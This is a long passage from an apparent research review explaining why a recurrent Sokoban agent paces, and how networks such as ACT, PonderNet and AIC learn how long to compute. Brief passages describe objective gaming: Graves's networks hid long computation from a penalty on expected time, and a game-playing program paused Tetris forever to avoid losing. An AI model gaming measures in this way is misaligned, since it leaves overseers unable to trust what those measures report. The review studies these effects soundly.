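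Taufeeque and colleagues built a small level with one box next to a target and two equally good paths for the agent. The agent took three steps to the right, returned to its starting point, and then took the left path. The program that finds cycles would record this as a six-step cycle at the start of the level in which no box moves, just as it would record a stall for thinking. But the network had nothing to work out, since either path would do.

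A recurrent network can change direction like this without any outside cause. Its hidden state changes at every step, so if two routes have almost equal support, a small drift can change which one is ahead. The winner-takes-all competition settles such ties quickly for boxes, but in this level the agent wavered over its own path, where ties may last longer.

The researchers then edited the hidden state on the first step so that the probe for the agent's direction indicated one of the two paths. Whichever path they chose, the agent took it without turning back. The edit gave the network no extra time, so the agent did not need the loop to solve the level. The same kind of edit rarely changed the agent's moves on hard levels, so its success here is what we would expect if the two paths were nearly tied and a small change could decide between them.

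The same method could separate wavering from useful thinking on ordinary levels. When a loop is about to start, researchers would write one of the competing routes into the hidden state, so that the agent commits to it at once, and then count how many levels it solves. The agent should solve as many levels in fewer steps if the loop came from a tie, but fewer levels if the loop gave the network time to correct its plan. Editing the path channels directly would probably work better than using the probe. In a later study by Taufeeque and colleagues, such edits to the channels for the agent's own path changed its move as intended in 53.2% of cases. That figure includes steps on which the agent was pushing a box, when these channels have no effect.

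Forcing the agent to take extra thinking steps does not separate the two causes well, because the extra ticks also give a tie time to break. The experiment that lowers the penalty for a no-op separates them better.

Chance can also produce loops. During training, the agent draws its moves at random from the network's probabilities, and a small *entropy bonus* for spreading those probabilities keeps the moves varied. If the agent steps off its route by chance and then steps back, it has made a two-step cycle.

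We can estimate how much wandering the bonus should cause. If Q is the expected return after a move and β is the weight of the bonus, the bonus and the reward balance when the probability of each move is proportional to

exp(Q/β).

In the replication, β is 0.01. A pointless two-step loop at the start of a 30-step solution loses at least about 0.42 points, counting the bonuses for single boxes. At this β, the move that begins the loop is at most about e⁻⁴² times as likely as the right move, so the agent would practically never make it. Moves have similar probabilities only if their returns differ by a few hundredths of a point or less. The entropy bonus can therefore explain why an agent picks at random between two equal paths, but not why it turns back after three steps, when the other path has become six steps longer.

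The same formula applies to the networks trained with a smaller no-op penalty. With a penalty of 0.09, two no-ops lose about 0.02 points less than a two-step loop, which favours the no-ops by about seven to one. With a penalty of 0.05, the ratio is about 20,000 to one. The bonus could therefore explain a good deal of the leftover pacing at 0.09 but almost none at 0.05, where wavering or incomplete learning is a more likely cause.

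A trained network only approximates this balance, so some loops may still be due to chance. Researchers can check by running the agent on the same level several times. A chance loop will appear in some runs and not in others, and it will disappear if the agent always takes its most probable move.

### Levels that are already lost

On a locked level, the network walks in circles until time runs out. Apart from pushes that move a box onto or off a target, every move leads to the same return, so the main remaining influence in training is the entropy bonus, which favours spreading the probabilities over all the harmless moves. On an 8 by 8 playing area, the resulting wandering soon brings the agent back to squares it has already visited.

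These loops come after at least one push and last until the end of the episode. Every level starts out solvable, and the agent can always undo a walk, so a loop that begins before the first push cannot be on a locked level. Keeping only those early loops excludes locked levels more reliably than dropping the loops after the last placed box, because an agent may lock a level with its first push and still place two more boxes.

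When a loop begins after a push, researchers could run A\* from the position where the loop starts to check whether the level can still be solved. This is slow, because the program may have to examine every reachable position. Reading the network's own estimate of its return is quicker but less certain. With 90 steps left and no chance of finishing, the agent can expect about −3.1 discounted points from step penalties alone, while a level that it will solve in 30 steps is worth more than 2. If the estimate is near −3 when a loop begins, the agent is probably not stalling to improve its plan. This check also covers levels that are still solvable but too hard for this network, which A\* would miss.

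In another kind of failure, mentioned earlier, the network keeps moving but endlessly swaps two boxes on one target. Taufeeque and colleagues compare this to *Sussman's anomaly*, a problem that Gerald Sussman described in 1973 in a program that stacked blocks.

In the usual version, block C sits on block A, block B stands on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The goal has two parts, and a simple planner finishes one part before it starts the other:

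- If it begins with "A on B", it moves C to the table and puts A on B, but then it has to take A off again to put B on C.
- If it begins with "B on C", it puts B on top of C, which is still on A, and then has to take both off to reach A.

The solution mixes the two parts. The planner has to move C to the table, put B on C, and only then put A on B.

The Sokoban network similarly plans a route for each box separately, and both boxes have a short route to the same target. The reward does not encourage swapping the boxes, because removing one from the target loses a point, and placing the other regains that point only later, after discounting and several step penalties.

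Swapping is easy to recognise because boxes move during the cycle, so researchers could exclude it by counting only cycles in which the agent touches no box. Dropping cycles after the last placement would not exclude it, because the agent keeps placing boxes until the episode ends. Taufeeque and colleagues report that such cases are rare and that the network usually handles dependencies between boxes correctly, so swapping can't account for much of the pacing.

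### A hidden state that has not settled

A recurrent network usually starts with a hidden state of zeros. Its first outputs can be poor because it rarely returns to such a state once it is running. If the outputs improve over the first few steps, an agent could learn to idle during those steps whether or not it plans.

*Multi-Step Prediction of Dynamic Systems with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) describes a common remedy called *washout*. Researchers run the network until the effect of the starting values has worn off, and only then use its output. According to the paper, there is no fixed method for calculating how long this takes, so researchers find a suitable length by trial.

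Schiller, Heinrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning the burn-in phase in training recurrent neural networks improves their performance*, trained networks on short segments cut from long recordings, starting each segment with a hidden state of zeros. They left the first m steps of each segment out of the training error and averaged it over the rest. In some cases, choosing m well reduced the prediction error by more than 60%, including on data that the networks had not trained on. Their analysis links the right choice of m to how quickly the network forgets its starting state. For example, if that state's influence halves at every step, about 1.6% of it remains after six steps.

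A version of this problem arises in reinforcement learning. In *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues trained a recurrent agent called R2D2 on stored sequences of past play from Atari games. A sequence may begin mid-game, so the network needs a hidden state to start from, but a state stored during play is out of date because training has since changed the weights. According to *Generalization, Mayhems and Limits in Recurrent Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022), they addressed this by using the first part of each sequence only to build up a hidden state and training the network on the rest.

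These findings do not carry over directly to a Sokoban level. In both studies, burn-in mainly makes up for earlier steps that the network has not processed, and a Sokoban level has no earlier steps when it begins. The Sokoban network also started each training level from the same kind of state, so it had ample chance to learn to play well from there. Wenke and Fleming (2019), in *Contextual Recurrent Neural Networks*, note that recurrent networks learn to correct for an arbitrary constant start. But their networks did better on a memory task when the starting state depended on the input, so starting from zeros can still hurt performance. *Generalization, Mayhems and Limits* leaves open how an agent should set its first hidden state when it is acting rather than training.

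The Sokoban network's design means it needs fairly little time to warm up. Every layer receives the encoded picture directly on every tick, so the network does not have to take in the board over several steps. The kernels that turn the picture into the beginnings of routes each cover 9 by 9 squares, and those beginnings are visible within the first step. After that, the network mostly extends, prunes and chooses routes.

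Settling also explains the pattern of stalls poorly. The time it takes for the effect of a network's all-zero starting state to fade should depend mostly on its weights, so it should be similar on every level. The agent should then idle at the start of any level where the walk to the first box is too short to fill that time. But the network loops on at most about 27% of medium levels, and its plan is much worse than usual when a loop begins. A fixed warm-up would not cause loops mainly on levels with poor plans. Levels with longer solutions also need more thinking steps, which would be odd if the steps only removed the effect of the starting state.

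Taufeeque and colleagues give another reason to doubt that the thinking steps only let the hidden state settle. On levels that the network solved only after six thinking steps, it had placed its first box about four steps too early without them. Across all levels, the first box took more than six steps on average to reach a target even without thinking steps, so in a typical level the hidden state has already had six steps to settle by then. This argument is suggestive at best, because the push that ruins a level may come well before the first box reaches a target.

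For the smaller DRC(1,1), settling is a more plausible explanation, because the levels that need more thinking steps do not have longer solutions. But its plan becomes longer and more accurate over the thinking steps, so settling can't fully explain its idling either.

Settling and planning can also be the same process. The Sokoban network forms a plan as routes grow, suppress one another and stop changing, which is one way for a hidden state to settle. The useful distinction is between needing time for this particular puzzle and needing the same time for any picture.

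Two experiments could test that directly:

- Researchers could run the network for six steps on a picture of an empty room and only then show it the level. This gives the hidden state time to settle without letting the network work on the puzzle. If the loops become as rare as they do after six steps on the real picture, the network was only warming up. An empty room is safer than another level, because routes from the other level might linger in the hidden state.
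- They could start the network twice on the same picture, once from zeros and once from random numbers, and count the steps until the two hidden states agree. This measures the washout time. If it is the same on levels with and without loops, it can't explain why the agent loops on only some of them.

### Waiting for the world to change

In many environments, something useful happens while the agent does nothing. In *Let it Cook*, Watson, Krishna and colleagues (2026) trained agents on several such tasks. In a cooking game, the agent puts three onions in a pot and the soup takes 18 steps to cook. In another task, a coffee machine takes 8 steps to heat up and 18 to brew, and the agent can fetch cream and sugar in the meantime. The agent receives a reward of −1 for every step, so it has a reason to finish quickly, but it can't serve the soup before it is ready.

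The agents in these tasks could commit to a wait of 5 or 15 steps, during which they observed nothing and the network did not run. Watson and colleagues put task reward first in training and, among equally good ways to play, favoured the one with the fewest decisions. In some environments, the trained agents waited for more than half of the task without doing worse.

An agent standing beside a pot can't be stalling to plan, even if it looks that way, because its network computes nothing while it waits. The length of the wait also depends on when the soup is ready, not on how difficult the next choice is. Watson and colleagues included a version in which the soup takes 36 steps, where idle periods should be longer even though the agent's decisions stay the same.

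*Deep RL Agent for a Real-Time Action Strategy Game* (Warchalski, Radojevic and Milosevic, 2020) describes agents trained to play Heroic – Magic Duel, a card game in which players use a resource called mana to put units on a battlefield. Mana refills over time. Players can also cast spells, which require no mana but are unavailable for 25 to 60 seconds after each use. In some versions, the agent could choose a four-second no-op even when it had a card or spell to play.

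Without spells, agents with and without the no-op won about equally often, and the agent with the no-op learned to avoid it. The researchers suggest that waiting gave no advantage because a player can hold only five cards and draws no more while the hand is full. With spells, the agents did not use no-ops less often as training went on. Waiting could have a purpose here because a spell is often worth saving for a better moment, although the researchers think the agents had not learned to time their no-ops well.

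These agents are a useful control because their networks had no memory. Each decision depended only on the current observation, so the agents could not use a pause to continue a calculation, and their no-ops must have had another cause.

Waiting can also give a player information. In the card game, neither player can see the other's available cards, and some units are strong against particular others. A player who waits may see the opponent's next unit and be able to choose a good counter to it.

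Some back-and-forth movement at the start of a task is physically useful. Watson and colleagues also used MountainCar, in which a car has too little power to climb straight out of a valley and has to roll to and fro until it has enough momentum. This looks like pacing on video, and a program that compared only positions would count it as a cycle. A program that compared full states, including speed, would not, because the car's speed is different each time it passes the same point.

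Researchers can test whether an idle agent is waiting or thinking by giving it extra thinking steps, during which the network runs but the environment doesn't change. During a no-op in an environment like the kitchen, the network runs and the soup keeps cooking. After six thinking steps, an agent that is waiting for soup still has to wait, because the soup hasn't cooked any further, while an agent that stalls to think should need less time before it acts.

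An agent in Sokoban can't be idling to gather information or wait for something to move, because nothing is hidden and nothing moves by itself. The same pacing in a driving game or a game against an opponent would be much weaker evidence of planning until researchers had compared it with the agent's behavior in a frozen world.

### Rewards that make delay pay

Discounting shrinks later penalties as well as later rewards. An agent that expects a bad outcome can therefore improve its return by delaying it. Suppose that acting now would bring a return V, that one idle step costs c, and that idling changes nothing else. If the agent idles for one step and then acts, its return is −c + γV, which is better than V when

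V < −c/(1 − γ).

The right-hand side is also the return from idling forever. Delay therefore increases the agent's return only if acting would give it a lower return than never acting again.

| Environment | Cost of an idle step | Discount factor | Delay pays if acting would return less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, penalty of 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.97 | −3.33 |
| Sokoban, penalty of 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.97 | −0.33 |
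| Heroic – Magic Duel | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |

In the card game, Warchalski and colleagues gave their agent +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with no penalty for time. If the agent is certain to lose, making the match last ten decisions longer improves its discounted return from −1 to about −0.90. The reward therefore favours drawing out a lost match by any move that works. This does not show that the agent's no-ops served that purpose, since standing idle in that game would probably speed up a defeat.

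A well-known example of delaying a loss comes from a program that did not learn by reinforcement. In 2013, Tom Murphy wrote a program that played Nintendo games by searching through sequences of button presses and scoring them by whether they raised values in the game's memory that had tended to rise while a person played. In Tetris, when it was about to lose, it paused the game because that was the best-scoring button press available, and it left the game paused. It had no hidden state that could improve during the pause, and it did not go on to play better moves.

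Some rewards directly encourage delay. In CartPole, a standard task that Watson and colleagues also used, the agent gets +1 for each step that it keeps a pole balanced, so the whole aim is to last longer. Adding a survival reward to a task that the agent can finish can encourage it to idle instead. If finishing gives 10 points and the discount factor is 0.97, an agent that could idle safely forever would get a higher return by idling than by finishing once the survival reward exceeded 0.3 points per step.

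A stall that postpones a penalty tends to come just before the bad event, whether or not the next decision is difficult. It may never end, and better play does not follow it. Researchers can test for this cause by removing the final penalty or the survival bonus and changing nothing else, which should make the stalls disappear. Networks without memory should also stall this way, because an agent can benefit from a delay without remembering anything.

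None of this can explain why the Sokoban network paces at the start of a level. An attempt that fails without moving a box on or off a target returns about −3.25 discounted points, the same as standing still until the time limit. An attempt can therefore return less than idling only if the agent pushes a box off a target, and no box is on a target until the agent puts one there, unless the level starts that way. No other penalty approaches while the agent idles. The ResNet, which was trained on the same rewards, almost never loops. The random time limits used in training do not help an idle agent either, because it gets no reward for reaching the limit. The researchers used them so that many episodes would not end at the same moment.

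### Moves that change the picture

People playing Tetris rotate falling pieces more than they need to. Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, argue that many of these rotations help players think. A *pragmatic* action, such as moving a piece over the gap it should fill, brings the player physically closer to a goal. An *epistemic* action changes the world to make a mental task easier, faster or more reliable. For example, players can rotate a piece on the screen to see how it looks in another orientation, which is quicker than rotating it in their heads.

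Their evidence comes from records of play. An earlier conference paper, *Some Epistemic Benefits of Action* (1992), describes software that logged each keystroke along with the game situation, and could also create situations for players. The paper drew on data from more than 30 people, who played six games. Some of the recorded translations and rotations made sense as ways to simplify the problem, but not as steps towards a chosen position.

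Rotating a Tetris piece is the closest human parallel to pacing, because an apparently wasteful move helps with the next decision. The rotation replaces a difficult mental calculation with an easier look at the screen, but it gives the player no extra time, since the piece keeps falling at its usual speed, whereas a stalling Sokoban agent gets more computation on a board that has hardly changed.

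The extra rotations in Tetris could also be slips, since a player who presses a button quickly may rotate a piece once too often and have to correct it. Players still over-rotate as they get faster with practice, and some kinds of backtracking become more common with skill. This is evidence against beginners' mistakes, but weaker evidence against slips caused by playing very fast. Timing can help identify slips. A rotation made as soon as a piece appears, before the player has had time to choose a place for it, is more likely to be a way of looking at the piece, while an extra rotation at the end that the player immediately reverses looks more like a slip.

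Moving could also help the Sokoban network by changing the picture it receives. The kernels that read the picture mark squares around the player as possible starts of routes, so a loop gives the network several slightly different starting points, which might make a route easier to find. If so, standing still should help less than walking. But when researchers replaced the loops with thinking steps, in which the player stands still, the agent usually continued to play in the same way, so in most cases it did not need the changes in the picture.

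Feed-forward networks would also be good for studying epistemic moves. A feed-forward network can't gain from extra time, but it can gain from a more helpful picture, so these moves are among the few kinds of preparation it could learn. The ResNet doesn't walk in loops, which suggests that walking around does little to help it read a Sokoban board. Researchers might well find epistemic moves in a network without memory that plays a game like Tetris, where turning a piece changes its shape on the screen.

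### Causes and tests compared

The table compares the results we would expect from each cause. A memoryless network, such as the ResNet, starts afresh at every step. The third column gives the change that best separates each cause from computation for the current puzzle. The first row gives the result we would expect if the agent did stall to do that computation.

| Cause of the stall | Six imposed thinking steps | Distinguishing test | Could a memoryless network do it? | Sokoban network |
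|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation for this puzzle | Fewer stalls | Make the agent commit to a route before the loop: it solves fewer levels | No | Fits most early loops |
| Wavering between routes | Often fewer stalls | Make the agent commit to a route before the loop: it solves as many levels | Yes | Seen in a handmade level |
| Locked level | No change once the level is locked | Run a solver from the position where the loop starts | Yes | Seen, until time runs out |
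| Unsettled hidden state | Fewer stalls | Run the network on an empty room first: the stalls still become rarer | No | Possible for some loops |
| Waiting for an event | No change | Let the world run on while the agent waits: the stalls become shorter | Yes | Excluded by the rules |
| Postponing a penalty or collecting a survival reward | No change | Remove that penalty or reward | Yes | Excluded at the start of a level |
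| Making the picture easier to read | Little change | Replace the moves with an equally long pause: the agent plays worse | Yes | Unlikely for most loops |

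## Networks that learn how long to compute before each output

Several of the rival explanations for idling arise only because a stalling agent gains time by taking extra steps in its environment, and those steps can have another purpose, or none. Some networks instead compute for longer between receiving an input and giving an output, while the environment does not change. A learned signal inside the network determines when it stops. Researchers can measure how long such a network computed and compare that with the difficulty of the input.

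DRC(3,3) always runs three ticks per step and has no way to adjust that number. If it could run thirty ticks before a risky push and one before an easy move, it would have no reason to pace. Networks that can vary their computing time help test the inference from stalling to planning. Training shapes their computing time directly, so if that time is a poor guide to how hard a problem is or how much extra computation helps, pacing is unlikely to be a better one.

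### Adaptive Computation Time

An ordinary recurrent network updates its hidden state once for each input. The method that Graves (2016) introduced in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, or ACT for short, lets the network update several times on the same input before it moves on. For each input, it works as follows:

1. After update number n, an extra output called the *halting unit* produces a value hₙ between 0 and 1, calculated from the hidden state.
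2. The network adds up the halting values and stops at the first update, N, where the total reaches 1 − ε. Graves set ε to 0.01. Without it, the network would always need at least two updates, because the halting unit can approach 1 but never reach it.
3. Each update before the last gets its halting value as a weight. The last one gets the *remainder*, R = 1 − (h₁ + … + h_{N−1}), so the weights sum to 1.
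4. The network's output is the weighted average of the outputs it computed at the N updates. It averages its hidden states in the same way and carries the result to the next input.
5. The *ponder cost* is N + R. Training adds up this cost over all inputs, multiplies it by a weight τ, called the time penalty, and adds it to the prediction error.

Suppose the halting values are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The running totals are 0.1, 0.4 and 1.1, so the network stops after N = 3 updates. The remainder is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so the output is 0.1y₁ + 0.3y₂ + 0.6y₃ and the ponder cost is 3 + 0.6 = 3.6. With τ = 0.01, pondering adds 0.036 to the loss.

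The cost includes the remainder R because N is a whole number, and gradient descent needs something that changes smoothly. If training raises the second halting value from 0.3 to 0.4, the network still makes three updates, but R falls to 0.5 and the cost to 3.5. Training can keep raising the second value until the first two add up to 0.99. The network then makes only two updates, and the cost drops to 2 + 0.9 = 2.9.

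Graves also tried penalising a network that halts at random for its *expected* number of updates, but the networks learned to keep that number low while still computing for a long time. They set the first halting value just below the threshold, kept the following ones at zero, and halted many updates later. Nearly all the probability nominally lay on the first update, so the expected time was short. The last update had a tiny weight in the average, but the networks made its numbers so large that it dominated the output anyway. A measure of computing time is only reliable if it counts the computation that the output depends on, especially when training penalises the measure.

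### Ponder time and difficulty

Graves tested ACT on four artificial tasks whose difficulty he could set, and trained 20 networks for each value of τ. In the parity task, the network receives a list of 64 numbers, some of them 1 or −1 and the rest 0, and must output whether the number of ones is odd. Without ACT, a small network got almost 40% of cases wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. With ACT and a τ of 0.03 or less, the average error was below 5%.

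In the successful networks with intermediate penalties, ponder time grew roughly in proportion to the number of non-zero entries. When the penalty was too high, ponder time stayed flat and errors rose with difficulty. On an addition task, the most efficient networks used about one extra update per digit, the same number of steps a person would need for long addition.

Computing time did not always rise with difficulty, though. In a task that chained logical operations, some networks made more than ten updates to evaluate a single operation, the easiest case. Graves suspects that the networks learned one method for up to five operations and another for longer chains. In the parity task, some of the networks with the lowest penalties suddenly used far more updates beyond about 32 entries, probably because they had learned an inefficient method. Computing time depends on the method a network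 has learned as well as on the problem.

ACT hardly improved networks' predictions of the next character in Wikipedia text, but the networks computed for longer at spaces between words, and longer still at commas and full stops. They didn't compute for longer on identification numbers, although these are very hard to predict. More computation can't help predict a random digit, so an agent that weighed the value of computation wouldn't spend more on them.

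The absolute amount of pondering is much less informative. With low penalties, networks that all solved the parity task differed widely in how many updates they used. Graves says that a network's behaviour is quite sensitive to τ and that there is no obvious way to choose τ. He expects a network with no limit to ponder every input for as long as it can. In the Sokoban experiments, the step penalty and the discount factor play the same role as τ, so the length of a stall will also depend on those settings.

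### PonderNet

A stochastic successor to ACT appeared in two stages, beginning with *MEMO* (Banino, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2020). *MEMO* trained a separate halting network by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and an extra term that favoured fewer steps. The halting network received the number of steps so far and a measure of how much the main network's attention over its memory had changed since the last step. The change in attention matters because, if attention stays in the same place, another look at the memory will retrieve the same information.

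Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, then replaced this with a version that ordinary gradient descent can train. After each step, PonderNet produces a candidate answer and a number λₙ, the probability of stopping now given that it has not stopped already. The overall probability of stopping at step n is therefore

pₙ = λₙ × (1 − λ₁) × … × (1 − λₙ₋₁).

PonderNet treats the halting values from the ACT example differently, as the probability of stopping at each step if it hasn't already stopped. With λ = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, it stops at the first step with probability 0.1, at the second with 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, and at the third with 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.441, and it continues in the remaining 18.9% of cases. It gives the answer from the step where it stops instead of an average over all steps, so it can't hide a long computation in the way Graves described.

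The training loss has two parts:

- the prediction error at each step, weighted by pₙ,
- a term that grows as the stopping probabilities depart from a *geometric* distribution, in which the chance of stopping is the same at every step. If that chance is λ_p, the average number of steps is 1/λ_p.

The second term pulls the network towards a typical length that the researchers choose. It also keeps some probability on every length, so the network tries different ones. ACT's ponder cost, by contrast, simply favours less computation.

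In the parity task, PonderNet was more accurate than ACT and used fewer steps. It failed only when the researchers set λ_p to 0.9, which corresponds to about one step. When they set λ_p to 0.1, which corresponds to ten steps, it learned to use about three, so λ_p did not dictate the number of steps. ACT solved the task at only a few of the values they tried for the time penalty τ, and its results varied greatly between training runs. All of those values were within the range where Graves had found average errors below 5%. The two experiments used different learning rates and caps on the number of updates, so ACT seems to be sensitive to more than τ.

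PonderNet also passed a generalisation test similar to the test of extra thinking time in Sokoban. After training on lists with up to 48 non-zero entries, it was almost perfect on lists with 49 to 96, while ACT performed no better than chance. PonderNet used about five steps on the new lists, nearly twice as many as before, without any instruction to compute for longer. This is a clear case of a network responding to a harder problem with more computation and solving it.

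PonderNet randomly samples its stopping point on each run, so a single long computation may be due to chance. Researchers have to average the computation's length over several runs on the same input before comparing it with anything.

### Halting in recursive reasoning models

More recent networks apply a small set of layers many times to solve puzzles such as hard Sudokus. *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Es'kin and Smorkalov, 2026) describes how two of these networks halt.

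The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) has two recurrent modules, one of which updates at every step and the other only once every few steps. A fixed number of these updates makes up a *segment*. At the end of each segment, the model produces an answer and two estimates, one for the value of halting and one for the value of continuing. Training moves them towards these targets:

- For halting, the target is 1 if the current answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.
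- For continuing, the target is the larger of the two estimates after the next segment.

The model stops when the estimate for halting is higher than the estimate for continuing, or when it reaches a maximum number of segments. In a small share of cases, it must first run for a randomly chosen minimum number of segments, which lets it learn what longer computation would achieve.

This is a learned version of the value of computation, with no penalty for computing longer. If the answer now has a 60% chance of being right and another segment would raise this to 61%, the model should continue, however long it has already run. With perfect estimates, it would stop early only when it expected no improvement from further computation. In practice, small errors in the two estimates must often determine when it stops.

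The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) uses a single small network for both modules and drops the estimate of the value of continuing, which required a second run of the model. It estimates only whether its current answer is correct, and stops when that estimate passes one half. A puzzle that the model can't solve will keep it running to the maximum, even though the extra computation has no value. Under a rule like this, an unusually long computation is a sign that the model is likely to fail.

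It is harder to tell whether halting contributes to these models' results. On the Sudoku-Extreme benchmark, Es'kin and Smorkalov give accuracies of 87.4% for TRM and 55.0% for HRM. TRM evidently does well without estimating the value of continuing, but it also differs from HRM in its layers, its gradients and the averaging of its weights, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the halting rule. In the training procedure they describe, halting on one puzzle makes room for the next, which saves training time whether or not it improves any answers.

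Baek, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Recursive Reasoning*, trained a halting output alongside the main objective of a similar model. They report that performance keeps improving when experimenters run such models for more steps than usual. Like the results of imposing thinking steps in Sokoban, this shows that the models benefit from extra computation, but not that their own halting outputs allocate it well. Researchers could test the allocation by recording how many segments a model uses on each puzzle, shuffling these numbers among the puzzles, and checking whether accuracy falls.

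### Agents that always compute for the same number of passes

The networks described so far in this section stop after answering a question, whereas an agent's output changes what it faces next. *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning* (Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that apply one recurrent block a fixed number of times before every action. The block starts from zeros at each decision, so nothing carries over between environment steps and such an agent could not gain anything from pacing.

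They prove that extra computation can be necessary. For a given limit on running time, there is a decision problem in which every policy within the limit does arbitrarily worse than the best policy, which needs more time. In a second theorem, the best time-limited policy matches the optimal one on all the training tasks but is arbitrarily worse on infinitely many longer test tasks. A time-limited policy can therefore learn shortcuts that work on its training tasks and fail on others. The proofs construct these problems specifically to have these properties, so they don't show whether Sokoban has them too.

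In Boxpick, which resembles Sokoban, an agent moves around a grid, picks up boxes and puts them down on targets. On the harder versions, and on some robot tasks, performance rose up to tenfold when the researchers increased the number of passes from one to ten. In most of the grid tasks, performance peaked at five passes. In Lights Out, where pressing a switch also flips its neighbours, the ten-pass recurrent agent solved 72.3% of its training tasks on a board of 20 switches. A feed-forward residual network with several times as many parameters solved 0.3%. On the hardest version of Boxpick, both ended near 99%, although the recurrent agent learned faster.

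Ghugare and colleagues also measured when the extra passes matter by taking successful Boxpick episodes and estimating how much return a five-pass agent would lose if a one-pass agent made its next n decisions. The loss was greatest in the first half of the episode and fell towards zero once most of the boxes were in place. The calculation for Sokoban also favoured early stalls. The Boxpick result supports the timing argument but doesn't settle it, because it covers only successful episodes of one task and the two agents may differ in more than their number of passes.

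More computation could also help indirectly, because a better agent collects better training data. To separate the two effects, the researchers trained a second agent on data that the first had collected. The largest gain came when the second agent used five passes, even though the first had used only one. A one-pass agent that learned from a five-pass agent's data did worse than one that learned from its own data. So most of the benefit came from the computation itself.

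Using a fixed number of passes wastes computation if only some decisions are hard. *Looped Actor* (2026) adapts the proof of Ghugare and colleagues to construct a problem with frequent easy states and rare hard ones. For every candidate policy, one of the hard states contains a description of that policy's program. An optimal policy needs more than n² steps on the state that describes it, where n is the length of the state's description. If the policy's running time is fixed, it must therefore spend more than n² steps on every state of that length, including the easy ones. A policy that adapts its running time does the long computation so rarely that this adds at most one step to its average.

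### One policy for stopping and acting

In *Learning When to Think*, Salla and Stepputtis (2026) built an agent that learns how many passes of computation each decision needs. They call the method Adaptive Internal Computation (AIC). The agent encodes the current observation, then refines the encoding with the same small block up to eight times. Each pass produces action probabilities and a probability of stopping. When the agent stops, it draws its action from that pass's action probabilities.

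The agent chooses its stopping depth and its action as a single choice. Suppose it can make at most four passes, and its stopping probabilities after the first three are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.25.

| Final pass | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.8 × 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 4 | what remains | 0.24 |

The average depth is 2.36 passes. If the agent stops after two passes, which has probability 0.48, and takes an action that has probability 0.7 at that depth, the joint probability of the depth and action is 0.48 × 0.7 = 0.336. When the episode goes better than expected, training raises this joint probability, so the agent becomes more likely to compute for two passes and to take that action in similar states. Pacing in Sokoban could have developed in a similar way.

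AIC instead discourages extra computation by adding a *depth penalty* to the training loss, equal to 0.01 times the average depth divided by the maximum. An extra pass therefore adds 0.00125 to the loss. The pass takes no time in the environment, so it doesn't reduce reward through discounting, which causes most of the reward lost by pausing in Sokoban.

Each pass also produces an estimate of future return, and training improves all these estimates, including those from passes after the one where the agent stopped. The agent doesn't use the estimates to decide when to stop, but training them changes the representation that the stopping decision depends on, so AIC's gains may come partly from this training.

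### Why the right states matter more than the average depth

Salla and Stepputtis prove that varying the depth from state to state can beat any schedule that ignores the state, even at the same average depth. In the theorem, easy states give their full value after one pass. A fraction f of states are hard and need K passes. Stopping at an earlier pass d on a hard state loses at least Δ(1 − d/K), where Δ sets the size of the loss. An ideal agent makes one pass on easy states and K on hard ones, so it loses nothing, and its average depth is

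b = 1 + f(K − 1).

Any schedule that ignores the state and has an average depth of at most b loses at least fΔ(1 − b/K) on average. This includes schedules that choose the depth at random.

The worked example has four equally likely states. Three are worth 1 with any number of passes, and the fourth, the hard state, is worth 1/4 per pass, up to four passes. The ideal agent uses 1, 1, 1 and 4 passes, an average of 1.75, and scores 1. A schedule with the same average that ignores the state gives the hard state 1.75 passes on average, so that state yields 1.75/4 ≈ 0.44. The overall score is 0.859, a loss of 0.141, which equals the bound.

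The proof relies on the fact that, on a hard state, the loss falls linearly until pass K and then stays at zero. Passes beyond K are wasted, so varying the depth around its average can never reduce the expected loss.

The theorem shows what an agent could gain if it knew which states were hard and its action choices at each depth were fixed. A trained network has to learn both which states are hard and which actions to choose at each depth. The theorem also predicts no gain when all states need the same depth. On one of the test tasks, a simple grid world, one pass was enough for a perfect score, and the trained agent always stopped after one.

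A rule that looks only one pass ahead, like the one-step value of computation, can stop too early even when the values are known. If three successive passes give values of 0, 0 and 4, and each carries a penalty of 1, the rule stops immediately, although making all three is best.

### What AIC gained

Salla and Stepputtis trained AIC five times on each of twelve tasks, mostly simulated robots and grid worlds. AIC averaged 3.3 of the eight possible passes, with task averages ranging from 1.0 to 5.6. On four control and robot tasks, each decision took 31% to 44% less time than with a fixed eight passes.

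They then compared AIC with the best fixed-depth agent, which they chose separately for each task from depths of one, two, four and eight. AIC had a higher average reward on seven tasks, a lower one on four, and tied on one. The table shows six of the tasks. Each task has its own reward scale.

| Task | AIC's average passes | AIC | Best fixed depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze (walking through a maze) | 3.15 | 0.521 | 0.510 (4 passes) |
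| Scene (reaching goals in a scene) | 5.05 | 0.417 | 0.408 (8 passes) |
| PickCube (picking up a cube) | 3.47 | 0.493 | 0.491 (4 passes) |
| Puzzle 4x4 | 5.60 | 0.402 | 0.407 (8 passes) |
| FourRooms (navigating a grid) | 2.43 | 0.951 | 0.973 (8 passes) |
| RareEvent (stacking with rare slips) | 1.86 | 0.592 | 0.634 (1 pass) |

The differences are small in both directions, and only three of the seven wins are statistically significant. AIC clearly failed in FourRooms, where it stopped too early, so a short computation did not mean that the decision was easy. It performed worse than a fixed agent with the same average depth at all twenty combinations of training weights that the researchers tried.

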